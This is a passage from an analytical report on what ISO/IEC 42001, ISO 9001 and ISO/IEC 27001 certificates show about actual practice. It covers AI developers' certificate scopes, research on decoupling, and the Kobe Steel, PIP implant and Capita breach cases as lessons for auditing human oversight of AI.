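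**Training.** OpenAI's description gives the best reason to think training is in scope, because it includes models as well as products and names OpenAI's role as an AI producer, which in ISO's vocabulary means an organisation that designs and develops AI systems. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite family of language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Anthropic refers to policies and processes for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, which could include training but needn't include every model.

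Google's list consists of products and doesn't name Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. Yet Google told customers the certificate shows that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". That claim is stronger than a management-system certificate can support, even if training is in scope.

Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models includes models that OpenAI trained, and Amazon's Bedrock includes models from Anthropic. Microsoft can't supervise a training run at OpenAI, so its certificate isn't evidence that anyone supervised one. The same applies to Amazon's certificate and Anthropic's training runs.

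A company that sells its own model could leave training outside the scope of its certificate, because it draws the boundary of its own management system. It could treat its research laboratory as a supplier to the product division. The auditor would then check how the product division deals with that supplier, and might never meet the people who can stop a training run. Many auditors would accept a reasonable argument that training is in scope anyway. The standard has a group of controls on the life cycle of AI systems, so an auditor who examines a chatbot should ask how the company developed the model behind it.

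None of these developers mentions internal use of unreleased models when describing its certificate. OpenAI's wording gives some reason to think that such use is out of scope, because it lists the roles of producer and provider but not AI user. A company whose engineers rely on a model to write software is using AI, even if it made the model itself. OpenAI could reasonably count a week of pre-release testing as part of producing a model, but that is harder to argue when the model does real work for months.

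Scope statements don't normally list functions for stopping a model, so the absence of one means little. A reader would need to check the statement of applicability and the technical documents behind it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can presumably turn it off, but it is harder to establish who may give the order, on what evidence, and whether they would give it when large customers depend on the model. The standard doesn't require a stop function, so an auditor could find everything in scope and in order without asking these questions.

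IBM's Granite models are open source, so other people can run their own copies. IBM can stop distributing a version it finds dangerous, but no management system would enable it to halt copies others have already downloaded.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's certified management system includes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public framework for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic's announcement describes the certification as one that "builds on" this policy and other work, which could be true either way. If the policy is part of the system, the auditor has to check whether Anthropic follows it, and a broken commitment could lead to a nonconformity. Otherwise, Anthropic could break the commitment and keep a clean audit record.

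A buyer could resolve much of this by asking a developer whether the certificate's scope includes unreleased models, and whether the auditor spoke to anyone with the authority to stop one.

### Why a provider's certificate is weak evidence about its customers

Suppose the supplier of the credit-scoring system in the earlier examples had built it on Amazon Bedrock. Both lenders would then depend on a service with a certified management system. Officers can reverse a refusal at Lender A but not at Lender B. Amazon's certificate is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't use it to tell the two lenders apart.

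Amazon tells customers that they are "not automatically certified by association". According to AWS's *New compliance guide available*, customers must define the scope of their own management systems, implement the controls and show their own auditors that they conform to the standard. Microsoft tells users of Microsoft 365 Copilot that they can use its certification in their compliance assessment, but must engage an assessor for their own organisation and implementation. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* gives examples of what the customer remains responsible for, including the permissions it sets and how it rolls out AI agents.

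Microsoft also tells customers that they can speed up their own compliance by "inheriting governance controls". This is fair for work that Microsoft does for them, such as testing a service before release or documenting its limits. A lender's auditor might accept Microsoft's certificate as evidence that the lender chose its supplier with some care, but the lender would still have to provide its own credit officer with the time and authority to overrule a score.

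The provider's certificate may still be weak evidence that a lender is careful, since careful lenders might be more likely to choose certified providers. But most of the large providers are certified, so even a careless lender will probably end up with one.

Supply chains can be longer than this. According to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*, Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models in 2025 and now offers Anthropic's Claude models too. When an officer at Lender A uses Copilot with Claude to summarise an application, Anthropic trained the model, Microsoft built it into a product, and the lender decides what to do with the summary. All three could hold valid certificates even if none had checked whether the summary leaves out facts that would have changed the officer's decision.

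### What the developers disclose about their audits

Patil reports that Amazon completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit in March 2026 found no nonconformities and made no observations on possible improvements, the second such result in a row according to Help Net Security. Microsoft calls the 2026 audit a recertification, but Collab365's term, "surveillance audit", is more precise because a certificate from March 2025 would not need renewal until 2028.

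A clean surveillance audit is better evidence than the certificate alone, because a company can be certified with several minor nonconformities outstanding. How much better depends on how often badly run management systems also have one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of well-run systems have a clean audit, as do 40% of badly run ones, because the auditor examines only part of the system. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a buyer who was 50% confident that the management system is well run would become 67% confident. The 67% does not apply to whether people catch the AI system's errors.

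Companies also choose which results to publish. If four of ten developers' surveillance audits were clean, the public might see announcements of those four and nothing about the other six.

The absence of improvement observations for Microsoft is hard to interpret. Between the two audits, Microsoft added another company's models to Copilot and brought Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, into the certification's scope. An auditor who examined these changes closely might be expected to suggest at least one improvement, but auditors don't have to record suggestions, and Microsoft had a year to prepare.

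Help Net Security lists human oversight among the areas that the certification evaluates. The standard lets organisations choose their own oversight controls, so these could range from a paragraph in a policy to a tested procedure for stopping an agent. To find out, a reader would need to know which controls Microsoft chose and how the auditor checked them.

The announcements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not specify the controls the companies included or excluded, the number of audit days, the records the auditors sampled or the people they interviewed. Customers may be able to get some of this information. Microsoft offers a report with its certificate on its Service Trust Portal, and Anthropic invites customers to request copies of its compliance documents. OpenAI's portal has a document called "ISO SoA", short for statement of applicability, but doesn't indicate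 which ISO standard it covers. The portal's introduction mentions only security and privacy certificates, so the document may well be for one of those.

EY CertifyPoint is unusually frank about the limits of its audits. On Google's ISO 9001 certificate, it cites the inherent limitations of assessments based on samples and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". The same caution makes sense for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which also rely on samples.

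### Why developers get certified and what it changes

The reasons developers give for getting certified are mostly about customers. The four benefits Manfra lists for Google Cloud's certificate are all for customers, including more confidence in Google's services and support for their own compliance. On its ISO/IEC 42001 page, Google refers potential customers who want more information to its sales team. Oracle cites a McKinsey survey to argue that companies hold back from adopting AI because they don't trust it, rather than because it lacks capabilities. Oracle also mentions readiness for new rules such as the EU AI Act. CEPA describes the certificate as valuable for "nervous corporate customers".

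Anthropic hopes the certificate will reassure the public as well as its partners about its commitment to AI safety. In a separate document, it lists the certificate among its safety measures, alongside testing before deployment, and describes such certifications as independent validation of its risk frameworks. Unlike the certificate, testing can provide evidence of what a model does.

A developer's decision to apply for a certificate reveals less about its oversight as more customers insist on one. A certificate sought for commercial reasons can still have value, since a company can improve its oversight to win a contract.

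Some companies say certification changed how they work. Vanta, which sells compliance software, writes that its audit led to "meaningful changes". It combined its policies for several ISO standards into one set, added considerations specific to AI, and created an impact assessment with different questions for each AI feature of its product. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

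Vanta helps other companies prepare for the same audit, so it has an interest in telling this story. But the changes it describes are specific enough to be believable, and the impact assessment could matter for oversight. A team that has to write down what happens when a feature gives a wrong answer may notice that nobody is in a position to correct it, though Vanta doesn't report that this happened.

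Google Cloud's experience suggests that a large developer may change less when it seeks certification. Google Cloud had the consultancy Coalfire assess its AI work against ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, separately from the certification audit. Coalfire's assessor found that Google had been working on responsible AI for a long time, and Google Cloud says it adapted its existing risk processes. If these accounts are right, the certificate was mostly outside confirmation of existing practice.

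## What ISO 9001 certification has shown about actual practice

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, dates from 1987 and so has a much longer record than ISO/IEC 42001. It belongs to the ISO 9000 family, and researchers often call the certificate ISO 9000 as well. A certified manufacturer has procedures for inspecting its goods, handling complaints and correcting mistakes, and an outside auditor checks them much as an auditor does under ISO/IEC 42001.

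The research is moderately encouraging about whether certified organisations follow their own procedures. In the most relevant study, plants that certified early followed required procedures better than similar uncertified plants. The advantage was smaller for plants that certified later, and compliance slipped over time after certification. It is harder to tell whether the procedures achieve their purpose, because many studies measure sales or business survival instead. A Japanese steelmaker and a French implant manufacturer both falsified records for years while auditors kept approving their quality systems.

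### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the rules help with the work. An organisation that followed all these rules might work less efficiently, but one that openly dropped them would lose the trust of the people it depends on. Organisations therefore keep the rules on paper and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They thought it survives because managers avoid close inspection and people assume that others are acting in good faith.

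Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, split the idea in two:

- In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, or breaks it routinely.
- In means–ends decoupling, it does carry out the policy, but this has little to do with the result the policy is supposed to bring about.

A lender shows policy–practice decoupling when its credit officers skip the reviews they have promised. It shows means–ends decoupling when the officers open every file but have no way to recognise a wrongful refusal.

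Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, because outside monitoring makes it harder to ignore a policy outright. If they're right, audits may turn some policy–practice decoupling into means–ends decoupling. A lender that can't skip reviews without being caught will hold them, but it may do so with as little effort as possible.

Whether an arrangement counts as means–ends decoupling depends on the end in question. Lender B's sign-off achieves its stated aim of making a named person accountable, but it does nothing to protect applicants.

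### What ISO and the IAF told customers to expect

A two-page joint statement by ISO and the IAF, which ANAB dates to July 2009, explains what a customer could infer from an ISO 9001 certificate, so it is still a useful benchmark for this research.

Within the certified scope, a customer should expect the organisation to specify the characteristics of its products, and then monitor and control them. The organisation should correct defects, including those it discovers after delivery, and find their causes so that they don't recur. It should also understand which laws apply to its products. Together, these expectations amount to an assurance that the organisation's practice matches its policies.

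An organisation certified to ISO 9001 is expected to supply products that consistently meet its customers' requirements. According to IAF and ISO, those requirements can come from a contract, the organisation's advertising or common practice in its industry. A certificate doesn't imply that the product is better than a competitor's.

A builder who orders steel from a certified mill should nearly always get steel of the strength she ordered, although it may be no stronger than anyone else's. Her order specifies the strength, and a laboratory can test for it. Human oversight of AI often has no such figure to test against. For example, a refused loan applicant hasn't agreed with the lender on how many wrongful refusals are tolerable. Good results for ISO 9001 would therefore carry over to ISO/IEC 42001 only in part, because quality management usually has an outside customer who defines success.

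### Whether certified plants follow their procedures

Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, asked almost the same question that a buyer has about a certified lender. They matched certified medical device factories with similar uncertified ones and used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections over time to measure how well each factory complied with required processes.

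This is a better test than most. The plants didn't choose or hire the FDA's inspectors, so the inspectors faced little of the client pressure that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The inspections also measure compliance directly, while profits depend on many other things.

Plants that were certified early, while the standard was still spreading, tended to comply significantly better than matched plants without certificates. The difference was smaller for plants certified later. Compliance also deteriorated over time after certification.

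The difference between early and late plants has at least two plausible explanations. Managers of early plants may have sought certificates because they cared about quality, while later plants may have needed them to keep their customers. Audits may also have become less demanding as more certification bodies competed for clients. In either case, buyers can infer less from a certificate once certificates are common.

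The decline after certification is more troubling, because surveillance audits are supposed to prevent it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 newly certified lenders carry out their reviews as written, compared with 60 of 100 similar lenders without a certificate. If four of the certified lenders stopped doing so each year and the auditors noticed none of them, the two groups would be level after five years, and the lenders that had stopped would have renewed their certificates once.

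Gray and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that a lender with ten years of certification is a safer choice for a buyer than one first certified last spring. Ten years of certificates show that the lender passed several audits, but it may have prepared most carefully for the first one.

Three things limit how far the study applies to AI oversight. Matching can account only for differences the researchers could observe, so a plant with an unusually conscientious manager might have certified early and done well in inspections even if the certificate contributed nothing. Device makers also face government inspections whether or not they are certified, and many users of AI have no equivalent. Finally, the FDA revised its quality rules for device makers in 1996 to bring them closer to ISO 9001, so preparing for one kind of inspection probably helped with the other.

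Even so, the study is decent evidence that a management-system certificate can accompany better practice, at least for a while. It has less bearing on means–ends decoupling, because a plant can follow every required procedure and still make a poor device.

Many of the first holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are large technology companies whose customers were already asking for reassurance. These companies may have more in common with the later device plants than with the early ones, so today's certificates may not be stronger evidence than later ones, even though the standard is new.

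### How certified companies use the standard

An average can hide large differences between certified companies. Naveh and Marcus (2005), in *Achieving Competitive Advantage through Implementing a Replicable Management Standard*, distinguished between installing ISO 9000 and using it. Installing the standard means writing the procedures and fitting them to the company's existing systems, while using it means that employees work by the procedures every day and treat them as a starting point for further changes. They found that operations improved when companies used the standard, though better operations didn't necessarily lead to better business results.

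For the lender, installation would mean having a review procedure, a log and trained officers. Use would mean that officers consult the procedure when they are unsure about a file, and that someone changes the procedure when the log shows a pattern of mistakes. A lender could pass an audit with installation alone, although a good auditor would probably find fewer problems at a lender that also used the procedure and log this way.

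In surveys, a manager who is proud of her quality system will tend to rate both its use and its results highly, so the two will be correlated even if one didn't cause the other.

Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, tried to get past this pride by interviewing nearly 50 managers and employees away from their workplaces. Many were critical of ISO 9000, and their support for it was often superficial. Boiral grouped them as quality enthusiasts, dissidents and "ceremonial integrators". Only the enthusiasts talked about the standard much as managers talk about a successful quality programme. Boiral concludes that certification works as a rite of passage, and that people's strategies for handling it depend on how far they support the standard.

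Fifty interviews can't show how common each attitude is, and an employee who finds the paperwork pointless may still fill it in correctly. But the interviews suggest a problem for auditors. A ceremonial integrator at Lender A could tell an auditor exactly how the review works and what to do when she disagrees with the score, even if she never disagrees with it. She might be more candid in an informal conversation than in an audit.

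Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 certificates. They found that firms implemented the standard more thoroughly when customers monitored them or were likely to penalise them for failing to comply.

This finding means the certificate's value depends partly on what buyers do with it. A large customer that visits Lender A and asks to see some refusals gives the lender a reason to keep the reviews going between audits. If every customer files the certificate away, the lender has only its auditor to satisfy. Loan applicants can rarely apply this kind of pressure, because they don't see the lender's procedures and may have nowhere else to borrow.

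Research on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, supports the same conclusion. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities with high-quality implementation had better environmental performance than certified facilities with low-quality implementation. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone how well a facility has implemented the standard.

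### Better firms or better practice?

If certified companies perform better than others, it may be because better companies are more likely to get certified (selection), because certification improves them, or both.

A buyer choosing between lenders today may not care which it is, since a certificate is good news either way. The difference matters to a government or a large customer that is thinking of making certification compulsory. Suppose that half of 100 lenders start out with effective oversight, and that 60 of the 100 get certified. (All the figures are invented.)

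Under pure selection, 40 of the 50 lenders with effective oversight get certified, as do 20 of the other 50, and no lender's oversight changes. Under a pure effect, both groups are equally likely to get certified, so 30 lenders from each do, and preparing for the audit fixes oversight at 10 of the 30 whose oversight was ineffective.

| Share of lenders with effective oversight | Pure selection | Pure effect |
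|---|---|---|
| Certified lenders | 67% | 67% |
| Uncertified lenders | 25% | 50% |
| All lenders, if certification becomes compulsory | 50% | 67% |

The certified lenders look the same in both columns. But a law requiring every lender to get certified would raise the share with effective oversight from 50% to 67% under a pure effect, and would not change it under pure selection. Either way, the certificate would no longer help a buyer choose a lender, because every lender would have one.

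Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to isolate the effect of ISO 9001 with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were afterwards far less likely to go out of business than matched companies that didn't. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

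Those differences are sizeable, and matching makes them more credible than a simple comparison would. But selection could still explain part of them. A company that expects to close within two years is unlikely to spend money on a certificate, and its owners may foresee the closure long before it shows up in any data a researcher could match on. The outcomes are also only indirect evidence of whether employees follow procedures. The injury result, which comes closest to measuring protection for people inside the company, is the weakest.

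Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, offer another explanation for growth. They followed American manufacturing facilities over 11 years and found that facilities grew faster after certification, but improvements in their operations did not account for it. The growth was greater where buyers had more difficulty getting information about suppliers. In their interpretation, buyers who can't observe a supplier's quality treat the certificate as a sign of it and place more orders.

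In the economic theory of signalling, a signal is informative if good firms can send it more easily than bad ones. Certification could meet this condition, because a lender whose officers already review refusals with care mostly has to write down what they do, while a careless lender has to change its practice or fake it. If faking is easy, the careless lender can get certified with about as little effort, and the certificate loses its value as a signal. Terlaak and King found that buyers acted as if certificates were informative, but the buyers might have been wrong. A buyer who never inspects the goods closely could keep rewarding certified suppliers for a long time without learning that they are no better.

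*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) treats certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, as a way for companies to reassure business partners who can't easily observe them. If so, a facility could have good environmental management but no certificate because its customers are close enough to see for themselves.

*ISO 14001, EMAS and Environmental Performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa et al., 2020) is a meta-analysis of dozens of studies of ISO 14001 and EMAS, the EU's own environmental management scheme. On average, adopters had better environmental performance. Pooling many studies makes this average steadier, but if most of them compare companies that chose to adopt with companies that chose not to, it can't show whether adoption improved performance or better performers were more likely to adopt.

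The ISO 9001 findings suggest that organizations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have modestly better practices, probably partly because better-run organizations seek certification and partly because certification improves them. The first reason will weaken if buyers or lawmakers start to require ISO/IEC 42001. Improvement from certification could last, but Gray and colleagues' finding of decline suggests that it needs upkeep.

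### Falsified test data at Kobe Steel

In October 2017 the Japanese manufacturer Kobe Steel admitted that employees had falsified data on the strength and dimensions of aluminium and copper products. The company later found more cases elsewhere in the group, some dating back decades. More than 600 customers, including car and aircraft makers, had received affected products. Plants involved in the falsification held ISO 9001 certificates.

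The joint statement by IAF and ISO led customers to expect that a certified organisation monitors and controls the characteristics it has specified. Kobe Steel tested its products, but when a result missed the customer's specification, employees sometimes changed the number. This was policy–practice decoupling in a central purpose of a quality system.

ISO 9001 allows a company to release goods that miss a specification under a concession, which may require the customer's agreement. Japanese manufacturers call this *tokusai*. At Kobe Steel, employees used the term for products they shipped without asking the customer. An auditor who heard it in an interview might have thought the plant was following the standard, and would have had to ask for proof that the customers had agreed to find out otherwise.

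In its November 2017 report, Kobe Steel blamed a management style that put profit first, plants that accepted orders with specifications they couldn't reliably meet, and systems that allowed staff to alter inspection data. The last of these is the most relevant to an audit, because falsified figures will match the specifications however many test certificates an auditor checks. To detect them, she would have to compare the certificates with the raw output of the testing machines or have a laboratory retest the metal.

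AI oversight has the same weakness if the people under review write the records of their own work. An officer at Lender A who types in the time she spent on each file can enter any figure. A log the software generates when she opens and closes the file is harder to alter.

Most of the Kobe Steel customers who checked the products concluded that they were safe to use. Specifications often include a margin, so metal slightly below the ordered strength may still be strong enough. Because nothing broke, customers had little reason to check the figures, which helps to explain how the practice lasted so long. The same could happen at a lender whose scoring system is usually right, because skipped reviews would rarely lead to a complaint.

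The Kobe Steel scandal is better evidence about what audits can detect than about how often certified companies falsify data. Auditors had many opportunities to find the problem over the years. But it is a single case, and with over a million ISO 9001 certificates, some holders will be dishonest even if certification works well on the whole.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company, founded in 1991, that sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Its case concerns EU medical device law, not ISO 9001, but the auditor's task was similar. Under the Medical Devices Directive, PIP needed a notified body to approve and monitor its quality system and inspect the design file for its implants. A notified body is a certification body that an EU country has designated to check products under a particular law. PIP chose and paid its notified body, the German company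 TÜV Rheinland.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes how PIP's managers began to save money around 2000 by filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel that the rules required. They did so at random, so even a woman who knew she had a PIP implant couldn't tell which gel was in it. PIP left its industrial gel purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices to make it seem that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel.

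TÜV assessed PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP passed every time. TÜV announced each visit in advance, never physically inspected the implants, and never audited PIP's business records.

In 2009 the French supervisory agency received information about possible problems with the implants, and criminal investigations in 2010 uncovered the fraud. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Early studies indicated that these ruptured and leaked more often than other brands, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed or replaced. PIP went bankrupt, and its managers received prison sentences.

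Repeated audits are stronger evidence than a single audit only if each one has a new chance of finding the problem. If each audit had an independent 30% chance of detecting the fraud, for example, six in a row would all miss it only about 12% of the time (0.7^6). But if the fraud is visible only in the implants or the business records, and no audit examines either, the sixth audit is no more likely to detect it than the first. The same applies to an auditor who looks for skipped reviews in the review log every time.

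A check on quantities might have exposed PIP. If a factory makes 100,000 implants that each need 300 grams of gel, it must use 30 tonnes. If its approved supplier delivered only 10 tonnes, the rest came from somewhere else. A French appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in February 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court held that TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made.

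That is hard to reconcile with Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account, in which PIP falsified invoices to hide such a gap. Perhaps the false invoices didn't cover all of it, or perhaps the supplier's delivery figures would have exposed PIP. To guard against both possibilities, an auditor has to get at least one of the two quantities from someone other than the company.

The same method would work for human oversight. If Lender A's log shows 12,000 reviews in a year, averaging ten minutes each, its officers should have spent 2,000 hours on them. If the computer system shows that their accounts had application files open for only 300 hours, the log can't be right. An auditor could check this in a few minutes, provided that the log and the account data come from separate systems.

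### What the Court of Justice decided in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

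The answer came in February 2017. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release on the ruling, sets out the main points:

- A notified body has no general obligation to carry out unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. These include ensuring that the manufacturer follows its approved quality system, and deciding whether the certification can stand.
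- The purpose of the notified body's involvement is to protect the people who end up using the devices.
- National law determines whether those people can claim damages when a notified body culpably fails in its duties.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen add that the Court recognised a general duty to act with all due diligence. The notified body has some discretion, but it may not ignore signs of trouble.

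An auditor who does only the required minimum may never come across such signs. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV could have learned of the fraud, other than from public sources, if it had no duty to make unannounced visits. They think announced inspections alone are very unlikely to reveal a fraud like PIP's. In their view, certification isn't meant to detect fraud, and its success depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules.

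Certification can help an honest but disorganised company, because the auditor points out gaps and the company closes them. An announced audit of a company's own documents is weak protection if the company means to deceive.

National courts applied these duties to the same auditor and reached opposite conclusions. The rulings up to 2017 in the table are from Verbruggen and van Leeuwen. The later ones are from, in order, DW, Cyprus Mail (2021) and Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

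| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon | TÜV liable, with interim damages of about €3,000 per claimant |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence (appeal) | TÜV not liable, reversing the Toulon ruling |
| January 2017 | Toulon | TÜV liable in an action by more than 20,000 women |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | TÜV not liable to Schmitt |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence (appeal) | TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women |
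| May 2021 | Paris (appeal) | Women in a group of 2,700 should receive compensation |
| February 2023 | Aix-en-Provence (appeal) | TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each |

France's Supreme Court issued four decisions in the PIP breast implant litigation in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the earlier appeal judgments as "very different" from one another.

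The courts disagreed mainly about what should have made TÜV suspicious. The German court held that TÜV neither knew nor should have known of the problem before Schmitt got her implants. In 2013 the Toulon court held that an FDA finding against PIP in 2000 obliged TÜV to act. In 2015 the appeals court considered that finding irrelevant and thought the fraud too cunning for TÜV to be expected to discover it. PIP had deceived the French public authorities too, so a government inspector might not have done better than TÜV with the same documents.

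Schmitt concerned a directive on medical devices, so it does not set the duties of bodies that certify AI management systems. But the position is similar under ISO/IEC 17021-1, because a certification body that hears of no problem at Lender A can keep to the agreed audit dates.

EU lawmakers responded to PIP by changing what auditors have to do. As adopted in 2017, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which replaced the directive, requires notified bodies to visit device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. During these visits, they must test a sample of the devices or check samples from the manufacturing process.

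## What ISO/IEC 27001 certification has shown about actual security

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is a closer precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 than ISO 9001 is. Researchers have mostly studied how certification affects a company's share price, and there is very little good evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

Two investigations from 2025 are more informative. The British outsourcing company Capita, which had ISO/IEC 27001 certification, took 58 hours to act on a serious security alert. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which very probably had it too, had not rated the kind of attack that hit it as a high risk. Both cases show how a company can run a certified management system and still fail at a basic task, though neither shows that certified companies are less secure than others.

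### Why security is a close precedent

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both let a company set its own risk criteria and choose its own controls, which it lists in a statement of applicability. Lender B's approach of accepting a risk instead of treating it would therefore work under either standard. Many certification bodies offer both audits, often to the same clients.

Security failures often come to light in ways that failures of AI oversight may not. Thieves offer stolen data for sale, ransomware locks people out of their computers, and the law requires companies to report many breaches to a regulator. A loan applicant who is wrongly refused gets the same letter as any other refused applicant, so she may never learn that a credit officer should have caught the mistake. If credit officers miss most wrongful refusals, this could stay hidden for as long as the lender uses the AI system.

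Security failures can stay hidden for months too. The attack on 23andMe began in April 2023, and the company confirmed it only in October, after someone advertised the stolen data on Reddit.

### What researchers have measured

*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, which is typical of the research, covers 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and finds that share prices rose more than expected from market movements. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) and Podrecca and colleagues (2022) also studied how the stock market reacts to certification.

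A rise in the share price shows that investors welcome the news, perhaps because they expect the certificate to win contracts. It can do that whether or not it makes the company more secure. Investors also can't see inside the company, so their reaction is no better evidence of security than the orders that buyers gave certified manufacturers in Terlaak and King's research.

Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany about their motives for certification, its effects and the obstacles they met. The companies know their own systems better than investors do, but they were describing the results of their own decision to get certified, and the survey included no uncertified companies for comparison.

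Two sources deal with breaches directly, and both are weak. PECB, a company that sells training and certification, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. How much this shows depends on how many large companies were certified at the time. Suppose the list had 20 companies on it, and 5% of the companies that could have appeared there were certified. Even if certification made no difference, the chance of finding no certified company on the list would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. If only 1% were certified, the chance would be 82%.

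A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It concludes that access control, operations security and supplier relations are the areas of the standard that matter most for preventing breaches. This is plausible, and access control was a large part of the problem at both Capita and 23andMe. But the sample includes only organisations that were breached, so it can't show whether certified organisations are breached less often.

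### Why simple breach counts mislead

A better study would follow certified and uncertified companies over several years and count the breaches in each group, though its result could still easily be wrong.

Certified companies tend to be larger and to hold more valuable data, which is often why their customers wanted a certificate. This makes them more attractive to attackers, who may also have more ways to get in. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, lists digital technologies, platform-based business models and remote working as trends that add possible entry points to companies' networks. A company with a proper incident procedure is also more likely to notice and report a breach.

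These invented figures show how much this could matter:

| Per 100 companies, in one year | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 3% | 6% |
| Breaches | 30 | 24 |
| Share of breaches that the company notices and reports | 80% | 50% |
| Reported breaches | 24 | 12 |

Certified companies report twice as many breaches as uncertified ones, even though an attack on a certified company is half as likely to succeed. Someone who saw only the reported breaches in the last row would conclude that certification makes security worse.

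Other biases come from how companies decide whether to get certified. As with ISO 9001, careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Some companies seek it after a breach, so a study has to check which came first. Others follow the standard without paying for an audit, and if a study counts them as uncertified, it will understate the benefit of following the standard.

The same problems would affect a study of AI oversight. A lender that checks its officers' decisions carefully will find more wrongful refusals than one that does not check them, so it could appear to have the worse system.

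### Capita's unanswered alert

Capita runs services for companies and public bodies, including the administration of more than 600 pension schemes. In March 2023 an attacker stole data on 6,656,037 people from its systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million. It had first proposed £45 million, and the final figure includes a reduction for a settlement in which Capita admitted the infringements.

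The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against Capita describes the company as an "accredited organisation" for ISO 27001, which presumably means certified. It is unclear which parts of Capita the certificate covered.

Capita had a security operations centre, a team that reviews alerts from monitoring software and decides what to do about them. This is very similar to human oversight of an AI system. The attack went as follows:

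- **22 March, 07:52.** An employee's computer downloads a malicious file.
- **08:00.** The software raises a high-priority alert.
- **About 08:50.** A further alert shows that the team has missed its target for responding.
- **12:21.** The attacker logs in with a powerful administrator account.
- **24 March, 18:07.** The team acts on the original alert and isolates the computer.
- **29–30 March.** The attacker copies about 975 gigabytes of data.
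- **31 March.** The attacker releases ransomware and resets the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

The software raised the alarm within eight minutes, but Capita's staff took another 58 hours to isolate the first computer. By then the attacker had spread to other parts of the network, so this achieved little. Capita had consistently missed its response targets since at least September 2022. It has since doubled its number of analysts.

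An auditor could have found this problem without knowing about the attack, by comparing response times with the targets. If the operations centre was in scope, either the auditor didn't make this comparison or Capita kept its certificate despite the result. If it was out of scope, a customer who relied on the certificate would have been relying on an audit that didn't cover the centre.

Capita also lacked proper limits on its administrator accounts, so an attacker who took over one of them could move through much of the network. Penetration testers, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses, had reported this risk in other parts of the business in August 2022 and again in January and February 2023, but Capita didn't fix it everywhere. One unit dealt with it on 22 March, the day the attack began.

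Capita carried out 139 penetration tests in the year to March 2023, but none covered the affected systems, which didn't meet its criteria for testing. The ICO also found no evidence that Capita had ever carried out an internal security audit of the affected units. An auditor who counted the tests would have seen an active testing programme, just as an auditor who counts signatures at Lender B would conclude that a person reviewed every refusal.

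Capita's policy required business units to send their test reports to a central security office, which was supposed to record the weaknesses and track the repairs. But Capita told the ICO that its federated structure made an overall analysis of the reports impossible. This looks like a gap between policy and practice, which a certification audit is meant to find. An auditor would have had to follow one reported weakness across several business units to find it, rather than only check whether each unit had a testing procedure.

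### The risk that 23andMe underestimated

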